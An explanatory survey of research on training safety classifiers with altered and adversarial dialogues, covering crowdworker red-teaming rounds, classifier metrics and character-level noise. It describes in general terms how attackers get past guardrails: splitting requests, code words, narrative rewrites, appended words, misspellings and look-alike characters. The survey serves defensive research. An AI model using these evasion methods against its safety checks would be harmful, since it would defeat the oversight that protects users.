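# Generating noisy and adversarial dialogues to train safety classifiers

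## What safety classifiers do and how their robustness is measured

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a separate model that reads the messages sent to or from a language model and labels them harmful or harmless. Companies use these classifiers to block dangerous requests and harmful answers. The language model has usually been trained to refuse such requests itself, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get answers that this training was meant to prevent.

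Similarly, a classifier that detects a harmful request in plain words may miss the same request when it is misspelled, followed by random words or embedded in an elaborate story. Researchers therefore produce many altered dialogues, both harmful and harmless, and train classifiers on them. Whether this helps depends on how they make the data, whether the labels are right and what they count as an improvement.

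### Where the classifier sits

The simplest place for a safety classifier is in front of the chatbot. In *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, which introduced the BAND datasets of dialogues with added random words, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024) send every user prompt to a classifier that either blocks it or passes it on. A classifier can also check the chatbot's answers, and some classifiers check both prompts and answers. WildGuard, which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained on disguised and undisguised prompts, labels the prompt, the response, and whether the response is a refusal. The refusal label is needed because a harmless response may be either a proper answer or a needless refusal.

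Classifiers that read the prompt and the answer separately can miss some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers of Anthropic's earlier system split a request into innocent-looking pieces, or had the chatbot answer in code words that made sense only beside the question. Anthropic's researchers replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt while the chatbot is still writing. People hired to attack the new system found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. The new system also used about 50% more computing power. To reduce this, the researchers later added a first classifier that needs very little computing power and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second one that needs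 more.

Cost is also why the classifier is usually a small, separate model. Kim and colleagues built theirs on DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, and tested it with chatbots of about 7 billion. Developers can retrain such a small model quickly when a new attack appears, and they don't have to retrain the chatbot, which might disturb its other abilities.

A probe uses even less compute, because it is a tiny model that takes as input the internal activations the chatbot already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the use of probes against cyber misuse in its Gemini models. A probe is less independent than a separate classifier because it works only with the model whose activations it was fitted to.

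The input may be a single message (single-turn) or the latest message together with the conversation before it (multi-turn). Some messages can't be labelled without that context. For example, the label for "And how long does that take?" depends on what "that" refers to. Kim and colleagues give their classifier the message to be labelled and the seven turns before it. Some attacks exist only across multiple turns. In the multi-turn attacks that Kramár and colleagues generated, a conversation begins with an innocent or ambiguous question about computer security and becomes openly malicious over several turns.

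### How added words move a score

A user asks a chatbot how to thicken a tomato sauce, the chatbot explains, and the user replies, "Thanks, you killed it with that sauce." A very crude classifier might give each word of this reply a number and flag the message if the average exceeds 1. If "killed" has +6, "thanks" has −2 and the other five words have 0, the average is 4/7, or about 0.57, so the classifier doesn't flag the message.

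Now suppose someone appends three random words, "ribbon anvil thunder", to the thank-you note. If "anvil" and "thunder" happened to occur mostly in violent messages in the training data, they might have weights of +5 and +3. The note's total is then 12 over ten words, or 1.2, so the classifier flags it. Averaging can also hide harm. The classifier flags a seven-word message with a total of 9, which scores 1.29, but adding three neutral words lowers the score to 0.9 and the message gets through.

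Real classifiers are far more complicated, but dilution of this kind does occur. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 99.13% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of computer code. A probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words) missed only 0.4%, but it raised false alarms on 7.76% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe.

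Other changes that keep the meaning affect classifiers much less. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that paraphrasing instructions in English changed the verdicts of guards for AI agents no more than repeating an identical run did. The false alarm rate did shift in a few cases. Polite, wordy phrasing lowered it by 4.8 percentage points for one guard and raised it by 3.0 for another.

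### Changes that keep the label

Generating data reduces labelling work because one labelled message, the seed, can yield many altered copies that reuse its label. This works only if the change t is label-preserving, meaning that the label y of a seed x is also correct for the altered copy t(x).

Noise can make the original label wrong by destroying the request. If it scrambles enough letters, neither a person nor a chatbot can tell what the message asks for, but the copy is still labeled "harmful", and a classifier that trains on many such copies learns to flag gibberish. Rewriting can also make the label wrong, because a language model told to disguise a dangerous request as a story may write a story with nothing dangerous left in it.

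In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) tested whether people still find comments as toxic after they have been altered. They took 200 Wikipedia comments, half of them toxic, and made a second version of each with altered characters and repeated harmless words. Ten people gave 800 toxicity ratings, and nobody saw both versions of the same comment. Raters found the original more toxic in 14% of cases, and the difference between the versions was not statistically significant at the 1% level. The result supports this method of altering comments, but it doesn't show that any particular comment kept its toxicity. With only two ratings per version, the test could also easily have missed a small loss of toxicity.

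Kramár and colleagues use an automated rater to check that the chatbot's response to each rewritten prompt is harmful. This check removes rewrites that are no longer harmful, and presumably also some that are still harmful but that the chatbot refused.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let f be the classifier and L(f(x), y) its loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over unaltered messages. With altered messages there are two things one might minimise instead. The first is the average loss over random changes:

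E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ], with t drawn at random

The second is the worst-case loss:

E[ max over t of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

E is the average over messages and their labels. The first expression also averages over the random changes, while the second uses, for each message, only the allowed change that most hurts the classifier's performance.

Average loss and worst-case loss can rank classifiers differently. Suppose a message has three possible alterations, and classifier A has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.8 on them, while classifier B has a loss of 1.1 on each. A has the lower average loss, 1.0 against 1.1, but B has the lower worst-case loss, 1.1 against 2.8. An attacker who knew A would use the third alteration every time. However, B has a higher loss than A on the other two alterations.

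*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes the same tradeoff in general terms: training on random changes leaves classifiers vulnerable to small, well-chosen ones, while worst-case training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The paper proposes a compromise, training for low loss on all but a small share of the possible changes. Its experiments use images, so it is unclear how well the method carries over to dialogue.

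*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the worst-case objective a standard tool. It splits the objective into two nested problems. The inner one is to attack the current network by finding the input change that maximises the loss, and the outer one is to train the network to minimise that maximum loss. For images, the researchers approximated the maximum by taking small steps that each raised the loss. Searches from 100,000 random points around an image ended at very similar losses, which suggested that a much worse change was at least hard to find by this method.

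A dataset of generated dialogues can rarely keep supplying the worst change for the current classifier. Every update to the classifier may alter which change is worst, so the attack has to run again during training. *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy* (2021) draws random changes once and keeps them, whereas adversarial training must renew its changes at every iteration.

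Text also allows too many transformations to check them all. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) points out that computing the worst case over a set of transformations requires being able to list them, and there are around 10^89 ways to append twenty words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Researchers therefore work with a sample, whose largest loss can't exceed the true maximum and is usually lower. Even when the examples come from a strong attack, that attack was strong against a particular model at a particular time. Training on a fixed set of these examples still minimizes the average loss, though over a set that contains more hard cases.

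### Counting the errors

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which a message counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more harm and raises more false alarms. Imagine a service that handles 1,000,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful, with a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
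|---|---|---|
| Harmful (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless (999,000) | 4,995 | 994,005 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 0.5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 900 of 5,895, or about 15%. More than five in six flags are on harmless messages, even though the recall and false-positive rate both look good.

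Unsafe F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall on the harmful class, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Here it is about 26%. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, the same classifier raises 5 false alarms, so its precision rises to 99.4% and its unsafe F1 to about 94%. Only the mix of messages has changed, so an F1 score from a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to performance in production.

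Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of messages in a month-long trial on live traffic. That would be 500 flags per million, counting both correct and incorrect ones, compared with 5,895 in the example. Kramár and colleagues accounted for the rarity of real attacks when choosing their threshold, by weighting errors on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

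The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless messages are in the test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the same classifiers had a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder one.

Attack success rate measures the classifier and the chatbot together. Kim and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it passes the classifier and also gets a harmful answer from the chatbot. Rao and colleagues found that adding WildGuard reduced the rate for jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%. But the rate can also be low because the chatbot rarely gives harmful answers. When Kim and colleagues tested chatbots without any classifier, harmful requests with random words at the end succeeded 37.2% of the time against Falcon but only 1.0% of the time against Vicuna. Even an excellent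 classifier could therefore prevent very few additional attacks of this kind on Vicuna.

### Why harmless messages need the same alterations

Suppose a researcher appends random words to every harmful message in the training data and leaves the harmless ones unchanged. The classifier can then label every message correctly by checking for random words, without learning anything about harm. In use, it will flag harmless messages that contain garbled text, and it may miss plainly worded attacks. A test set built the same way would not reveal the fault, because the classifier would still get a perfect score.

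The remedy is to alter harmful and harmless messages at the same rate. Let p be the share of harmful messages in the data, a the share of harmful messages that are altered, and b the share of harmless messages that are altered. The share of altered messages that are harmful is then pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). If b is zero, this share is 1, and the alteration is a perfect signal of harm. If a and b are equal, the share is p, the same as in the full data, so the alteration provides no information about whether a message is harmful.

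Classifiers do exploit signals of which dataset a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained probes as harm classifiers on 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text. Several of these datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source of their prompts was enough to label them correctly. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Between 28% and 44% of the harm classifiers' most important features depended on particular datasets being in the training data.

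Matching the noise keeps a classifier from relying on form, but topic can also mislead it. An adversarial benign example, or hard negative, is a harmless input that looks like an attack or touches a dangerous subject. Kramár and colleagues include questions about well-known security breaches, as well as long conversations that resemble a gradual attack but never turn malicious. In WildGuard's data, harmless prompts are disguised by the same process as harmful ones. Without such examples, a classifier may not learn to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless question about the same subject.

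### Familiar noise and unfamiliar attacks

An in-distribution test uses new messages altered in the same way as the training data. A classifier trained on messages with random words at the end, for example, should do well on new messages altered that way. A test on held-out attacks uses a kind of alteration that was absent from the training data, which is closer to what a deployed classifier will face. Kim and colleagues ran both, testing their classifiers on the random-word noise used in training and on suffixes that a computer search had optimised to make chatbots comply.

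Classifiers can perform much worse on prompts from datasets they weren't trained on. Fomin measured this using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. The AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin kept each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it.

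Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guardrails and found a steeper drop. The best overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, had 91.0% accuracy on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on newly written ones, while an IBM model lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data. Some of the gap may also exist because the new prompts are harder, since many use professional or academic framings meant to be hard to spot. The new set is also small, with only 145 prompts, 135 of them harmful.

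Whether a classifier was trained on a type of attack does not alone determine how often it misses that type. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further study missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, a type included in its training data. Of the types kept out of training, it missed only 2.41% of published jailbreaks but 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as narratives. A single average over "unseen attacks" would have hidden the high miss rate on the rewritten attacks.

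Held-out attacks are also fixed in advance. An attacker who can see what the classifier blocks and adjust the next attempt comes closer to the maximum in the worst-case objective. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

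## Attacks written by crowdworkers to train dialogue classifiers

People wrote much of the early adversarial training data for dialogue classifiers by hand. An adversarial example is an input created or chosen to cause a model error, and adversarial training means training the model on such examples with their correct labels. A small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning, which a person notices but the software of the time often missed. Human attackers were therefore a more reliable source of correctly labeled examples.

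### Rounds of attack and retraining

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) adapted a method from software security in which some people build a program, others try to break it, and the builders then repair it. They started with a classifier built on BERT, a Google language model, and trained it on about 115,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. About a tenth of the comments were offensive.

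The researchers then asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. A message counted as offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Workers saw the classifier's label immediately and could earn up to five points, with two tries for each. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and had workers attack the new version. From the second round on, a message succeeded only if both the original classifier and the newest one marked it as safe.

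The workers soon found this harder. Their average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. In the first round, 74.3% of the messages they tried got through, compared with 18.3% in the third.

To test whether any 3,000 new offensive messages would have helped as much, the researchers collected the same number from workers who had no classifier to beat. Of these "standard" messages, 18.2% contained a word from a list of profanities, compared with 1.2% to 2.6% in the adversarial rounds. In a sample from the first adversarial round, 19% of messages used figurative language and 23% used negation, compared with 11% and 12% of the standard ones. The researchers added nine safe messages from ordinary small talk for each offensive message in both sets.

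The table gives the F1 score on the offensive class, in percent, for the original classifier, for the versions retrained after each adversarial round, and for a version trained on all the standard messages:

| Test messages | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Standard messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |
| Standard | 68.1 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 88.0 |
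| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial, all rounds | 0 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 | 41.8 |

The zeros follow from the design, because a message entered a round's data only if the classifiers under attack had missed it. The last two columns are more useful to compare. With equal amounts of new data, adversarial training gave a much higher score on adversarial messages, and the gap widened in later rounds. But the test messages came from the same rounds as the training messages, so these scores measure robustness to a familiar style of attack.

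As the first row shows, the final classifier raised about two and a half times as many false alarms as the original on the Wikipedia comments. Its precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, while its recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. Part of the change may come from the decision threshold, which the researchers tuned on adversarial messages. The choice of harmless data may also have contributed, because workers wrote only offensive messages, so the new data contained no harmless ones written to look offensive.

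### Collecting false alarms as well as misses

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had annotators look for both hateful messages that a classifier missed and non-hateful messages that it flagged. The classifier, which labels single messages, was first trained on about 469,000 messages from eleven public datasets. Twenty trained annotators then attacked it over four rounds of about 10,000 entries each, and the researchers retrained it between rounds. Other annotators checked the entries, and experts settled disputes.

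From the second round on, half of the entries were minimal edits that reversed the label. An annotator might redirect an attack on a minority at the local council, or add a "not" that turned the message into a defence of the group. A classifier can't label both versions correctly by relying on the words they share.

The classifier under attack got 54.7% of entries wrong in the first round, 34.3% in the second, 27.8% in the third and 27.7% in the fourth. Most of the improvement was on harmless entries, where the error rate fell from 64.6% to 23.7%. On hateful entries it fell from 49.2% to 31.7%, though it had been 29.7% in the second round.

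These rates are hard to compare across rounds. The annotators became more skilled, and in the last two rounds they took inspiration from real hate sites, which made their entries harder to classify. But they wrote the minimal edits without seeing the classifier's predictions, which probably made those entries easier to classify than ones they could revise until the classifier got them wrong.

Fixed test sets avoid this problem. On messages from the fourth and final round, the first two classifiers both had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 60.9%, the third had 74.8%, and the fourth had 76.0%. Adding the first round of attacks to the training data therefore did not improve the score, while adding the second raised it by 14 points. Adding the third raised it by about one more point, roughly as much as the score varied between training runs.

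It's unclear why the second round was so valuable. It was the first round to include minimal edits and the first in which annotators received a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and Vidgen and colleagues did not test these changes separately. Part of the gain came from weighting the new data heavily in training. A version of the third classifier trained without extra weight on any round's data scored 71.6% on the fourth-round messages, compared with 74.8% for the weighted version.

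They also ran the classifiers on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short messages designed to expose particular weaknesses, such as treating every slur as hateful. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the fourth. The second classifier, retrained on a round in which 65% of entries were hateful, correctly labelled 91% of hateful messages but only 67% of harmless ones, a lower share of harmless messages than the first classifier. The fourth, trained after rounds with equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries, correctly labelled 95% of hateful messages and 93% of harmless ones. This fits the idea that attack data needs difficult harmless examples too. But the list of weaknesses given to annotators overlapped with those HateCheck tests, so it was not a fully independent test.

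### Messages that are offensive only in context

The earlier attacks were single messages. In a fourth round, Dinan and colleagues showed workers the start of a friendly conversation and asked them to write an offensive reply that the latest classifier would miss. The average score rose again, from 1.6 to 2.89, even though this classifier had been retrained in all three earlier rounds. A reply could now be short and look harmless on its own, as when one person says they love to read and the other replies that reading the menu doesn't count.

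The researchers collected 3,000 such replies and trained classifiers with and without the preceding conversation. Context raised the F1 of a BERT classifier from 56.8% to 60.5%. When they also marked which part of the input was context and which was the message to label, F1 rose more, from 59.0% to 66.4%. For fastText, a much simpler classifier, context lowered F1 from 37.1% to 23.6%. FastText averages the vectors of all the words in its input, so the earlier turns probably diluted the last message, much as neutral words diluted the harmful message in the tomato-sauce example.

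### Provoking the chatbot instead

People had written all of these messages, but a classifier in use may also have to judge what a chatbot writes. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) therefore changed the target of the attack from the classifier to a chatbot. A worker in Build it Break it Fix it succeeds by writing something offensive that the classifier misses, whereas a worker in their Bot-Adversarial Dialogue task succeeds if the chatbot writes something offensive, even if the worker's own messages are polite.

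This produces errors that people attacking a classifier would be unlikely to write. In one test conversation, a user says he goes to the park to see whether he can take people's things while they aren't looking, and a chatbot without a safety classifier replies that this sounds like a lot of fun. A classifier given only the reply has no basis for flagging it.

Each conversation had 14 turns. Workers labelled every chatbot reply as safe or unsafe and estimated how much of the population would object to each unsafe one. Three other people then checked the labels. The finished dataset had 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those. Kim and colleagues later took seeds for the BAND datasets from dialogues collected this way.

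Adding this data to the earlier training sets raised unsafe F1 on new Bot-Adversarial conversations from 60.7% to 80.8%, while scores on the three older test sets fell by 1.5 to 2 points. A classifier trained on the same data without the preceding turns reached 78.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on context. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier had an advantage on this test because no other type was trained on conversations collected the same way.

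They also tested the classifier together with a chatbot, which changed the subject whenever the classifier flagged a message. On 180 adversarial conversations, human judges rated 55.0% of replies as safe with no classifier, 87.2% with a classifier trained on the earlier data (23 unsafe replies), and 94.4% with the new classifier (10 unsafe replies). But the workers had aimed these conversations at six other versions of the chatbot, so the test doesn't show how the new system would fare against people looking for its weaknesses.

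False alarms did not increase as they did on the Wikipedia comments. In ordinary chat, the system changed the subject in 0.3% of replies with the new classifier, compared with 2.6% with the classifier trained on the earlier data. One possible reason is that more than half of the messages in the new data were harmless, and they came from the same tense conversations as the offensive ones. But the rate was also 0.3% with another classifier, which was trained on automatically labelled text instead of the new conversations.

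### Timing the attackers

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how many minutes it takes to create a new attack, which a score on fixed attacks doesn't show. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they built a system in which a language model adds a sentence to a short story excerpt and a classifier rejects the sentence if it introduces an injury. They chose injuries because ordinary people can recognise them fairly reliably.

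The classifier went through three rounds of adversarial training. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased the contractors' examples. In the third, contractors wrote with the help of an editing tool, which highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Human labellers checked the examples from every round. For each adversarial example they added, the researchers removed an ordinary one, so the later classifiers did not benefit from having more data.

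Retraining roughly doubled the time an attacker needed:

| | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per successful attack, without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| Minutes per successful attack, with the tool | 13 | 26 |

The 44-minute figure has a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of the final classifier's remaining weaknesses were there from the start rather than introduced by retraining.

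Performance on ordinary stories did not change measurably. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious continuations in a test set of about 100,000. The false-positive rate was 25.5% for the original classifier and 24.5% for the final one. Because the original classifier missed only two, the test could hardly have detected an improvement, and it would have detected only a fairly large decline.

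A false-positive rate near 25% was acceptable here because the language model can write another sentence, and raters found no significant loss in story quality. In the service imagined earlier, with 999,000 harmless messages, the same rate would cause about 245,000 false alarms. Ziegler and colleagues also compared the classifiers at less cautious thresholds and saw no noticeable loss from adversarial training. But their result comes from one narrow task and doesn't hold everywhere, since precision fell more on the Wikipedia comments.

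### The limits of writing attacks by hand

At 26 minutes each, 1,000 successful attacks take about 433 hours of work. Ziegler and colleagues did not know what their contractors earned, but at the £16 an hour that Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators, each attack would cost about £7, excluding the cost of checking its label. Attacks also cost more as the classifier improves, because workers need more attempts to fool it. In Build it Break it Fix it, workers needed about 1.3 messages for each one that got through in the first round and about 5.5 in the third. Vidgen and colleagues took four months to complete their four rounds and needed an online system that could run the current classifier while people wrote.

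Labels also become harder to check, because the easiest way to fool a good classifier is often to write a message whose label is debatable. In the story experiment, labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary examples and 10.2% of adversarial ones. Contractors in the first round were supposed to submit only examples they believed to be injurious, but labellers marked only 46% of those in the training set as injurious. In the hate-speech project, agreement between annotators fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

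Attackers also repeat themselves. Some of the hate-speech annotators reused a sentence and changed only the group it attacked, until the researchers banned the practice. Such repetition can inflate test scores. Vidgen and colleagues found that a classifier performed substantially worse on messages from annotators who were absent from its training data, so it had partly learned the habits of particular writers. They then drew about half of each test set from such annotators.

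Researchers tried to steer workers away from their habits. For half of the single-message attacks, Dinan and colleagues gave workers a topic from a list of 1,365, such as commuting or Gouda cheese. Xu and colleagues found that workers often began with profanity, which existing classifiers already caught. They then instructed workers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects, which drew more unsafe replies from the chatbots. Workers who did well in their first conversation were also more likely to return, which made collection more efficient but probably meant that the data reflected fewer people's methods.

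Even with a good tool, the results still depended on who was attacking. Most of the contractors' successful attacks on the story classifier involved indirect or implied injuries. One of the researchers, using the same tool, took about an hour to find a continuation that the classifier did not flag even though a character plainly dies in it. The contractors' attacks had therefore made the classifier look more reliable than it was.

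Early attempts in this project to generate more examples automatically had mixed results. GPT-3 turned the first-round examples into 12,514 paraphrases for training, more than eight times as many as the contractors had written. People still had to label the paraphrases, and they judged only 21% to be injurious. Some paraphrases had presumably lost the injury, and the researchers had also discarded every paraphrase that the classifier flagged, which left a larger share of harmless ones.

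Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write attacks from scratch. They had no automatic way to tell whether a new example contained an injury, so they rewarded the model when two classifiers trained on somewhat different data disagreed. The researchers wanted injuries that a classifier missed, but the model often produced harmless sentences that one classifier wrongly flagged. Its examples were also too similar to each other. Labelling was the underlying difficulty, since if the language model could have recognised injuries better than the classifier did, the researchers could have used that ability to build a better classifier.

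## Training toxicity filters on misspelled and altered text

Software can alter labelled messages by fixed rules, which takes far less work than having people write attacks. Each altered copy keeps the original message's label, and the developer trains the classifier on the originals and the copies together.

### The kinds of change

A misspelling that a reader barely notices can strongly affect a classifier. Models such as BERT split words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so one extra letter can produce quite different pieces. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a study of how moderation software handles disguised messages, gives the example of "helllo", which BERT splits into "hell" and "lo".

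The table shows the main kinds of change, applied to the sentence "The bakery opens early on Sunday":

| Kind of change | Altered sentence |
|---|---|
| Typos | The bakrey opens eraly on Sundsy |
| Look-alike characters | The b4kery 0pens ear1y on Sunday |
| Spacing and punctuation | The bak ery op.ens earlyon Sunday |
| Inserted text | The bakery opens early on Sunday early on Sunday |
| Paraphrase | On Sundays the bakery starts business early |

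Simple rules can produce every alteration except paraphrase, which usually needs a language model and is more likely to change the meaning. Inserted text can repeat the message's own words, as here, or consist of random words, as in the BAND datasets.

The developer also has to decide how much text to alter. For the phishing detector in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025), the researchers altered about 10% of the characters in 30% of the training samples. In the bakery sentence, that would be three characters. They call this data augmentation rather than an adversarial attack because the program doesn't search for the changes that most increase the classifier's loss.

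The most damaging change differs from one classifier to another. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2024) applied eight kinds of change to harmful and harmless prompts and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Inserted punctuation cut the score of a small four-layer model from 0.981 to 0.563, but a much larger model based on Llama 3 still scored 0.999. Inserted text barely affected the small model, which scored 0.980, but lowered the large model's score to 0.877. Look-alike characters lowered the scores to 0.738 for the small model and 0.697 for the large one. A developer who picks the training noise by testing one classifier may pick the wrong noise for another.

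### Disguising the words that reveal toxicity

Kurita and colleagues assumed an attacker who can't see the classifier's scores but can download public comments with toxicity labels. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on about 1.8 million such comments and listed the 50,000 words it associated most strongly with toxicity. When a message contained one of these words, a program scrambled the word's middle letters, replaced some letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, or substituted a similarly spelled word. It also copied stretches of harmless words to the end of the message.

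The paper tests two defences: adversarial training on comments altered in the same way, and a "contextual denoising autoencoder", a model that learns to predict the original word from the altered word and its neighbours. It needs the neighbours because "duck" can be a disguised profanity or a bird. A toxicity classifier then uses the denoiser's internal representation of the text.

These are the results on Wikipedia comments, in percent, with F1 for the toxic class:

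| Classifier | Recall, unaltered | F1, unaltered | Recall, altered | F1, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 91.4 | 68.5 | 60.4 | 59.6 |
| BERT, adversarial training | 90.4 | 65.3 | 76.5 | 61.4 |
| Denoiser, ordinary training | 89.4 | 67.7 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Denoiser, adversarial training | 91.2 | 65.1 | 73.3 | 60.4 |
| Both combined, adversarial training | – | – | 79.9 | 62.8 |

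Adversarial training recovered about half of the recall BERT had lost, but F1 on altered comments rose by less than two points because the classifier also raised more false alarms. Judging by the recall and F1 figures, its precision fell from about 59% to 51% on altered comments and from about 55% to 51% on unaltered ones. On a smaller set of Twitter messages, BERT's recall fell from 72.1% to 34.2%, and adversarial training raised it only to 44.6%.

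Kurita and colleagues suspect that the classifiers overfitted to the training noise. The choice of words to alter may also have contributed. Toxic comments presumably contain more words from the list than harmless ones, so they would also contain more altered words, which would make alteration itself a sign of toxicity.

Nearly all of the lost recall came from the altered characters. BERT caught 60.8% of toxic comments when only the characters had changed, and 88.2% when the program had only repeated harmless words. The denoiser caught more of the comments with altered characters (64.2%) but fewer of those with repeated words (81.0%). This difference probably explains why averaging the two classifiers' probabilities gave the best results.

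Adversarial training requires the defender to guess the attack, including which words the attacker will disguise, and Kurita and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily switch to other words. The denoiser doesn't need a list of words, but its developers still have to anticipate the kinds of character change. There may also be no general pattern to learn, since swapping two letters produces different pieces in every word. Because the same program generated the training and test noise, the results don't show what happens when an attack differs from the one the developers expected. Kurita and colleagues cite a machine-translation study by Belinkov and Bisk (2018) in which training on artificial noise helped against similar artificial noise but not against natural errors.

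### Retraining on 300 messages

Wang and colleagues based their changes on real users' messages. Annotators read 2,000 messages in English and Chinese and found 121 toxic ones that the writers seemed to have disguised. The researchers derived eleven kinds of change from these. The most common, at 36.4%, was replacing a word with one that sounds the same, such as "nite" for "night". Two annotators then rated a sample of generated messages and gave them an average toxicity score of 4.51 out of 5.

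The researchers trained a BERT classifier to detect abusive tweets and generated altered versions of toxic messages. They picked 300 altered messages that fooled the classifier, added them to the training data with the label "toxic", and retrained. These messages made up only about 2% of the training data, but the share of altered toxic messages that the classifier missed fell sharply:

| Kind of change | Missed before (%) | Missed after (%) |
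|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 71.3 | 0.0 |
| Inserted characters | 56.1 | 2.5 |
| Swapped letters | 45.6 | 3.0 |
| Words that sound alike | 62.5 | 3.1 |
| Words translated into another language | 76.2 | 5.9 |
| Harmless text around the message | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Several changes at once | 81.4 | 3.5 |

Accuracy on the original test messages hardly moved, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

The test used the same kinds of change as the retraining. For every change to individual words, the program altered only the twenty words most characteristic of each toxic dataset. For look-alike characters, it replaced a letter with the most similar one it could find in the Greek and German alphabets. The classifier could therefore have reached 0.0% by memorising a short list of altered spellings, which would also explain why 300 examples were enough.

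The classifier may also have learned to treat odd characters as a sign of harm, because all 300 messages were toxic. The tests wouldn't show this, since every altered test message was also toxic and the original test set had no generated alterations.

### Altered text and current guardrails

Developers of recent guardrails still use these methods, though not all of them measure the benefit. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) describe an 8-billion-parameter guardrail from the software company ServiceNow. They trained it on about 328,000 synthetic examples, some of them altered with character noise, typos, leetspeak (digits in place of letters), paraphrases and changes in word order. On public adversarial benchmarks, the guardrail caught 92% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 11%.

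Kasundra and colleagues don't report an ablation comparing their model with the same model trained without the alterations, so these results don't show how much the altered data contributed. They also don report any test on misspelled text or the share of examples they altered.

Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025), in *PL-Guard*, did test guardrails on altered text. They took 900 Polish texts, mostly answers from language models, and made between 1 and 20 random edits to each, such as missing accents, keyboard slips and the errors that scanning software makes. The number of edits did not depend on the length of the text, so some short texts may have become hard for people to read too. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe texts, in percent:

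| Classifier | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 76.6 | 67.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.0 | 75.3 |
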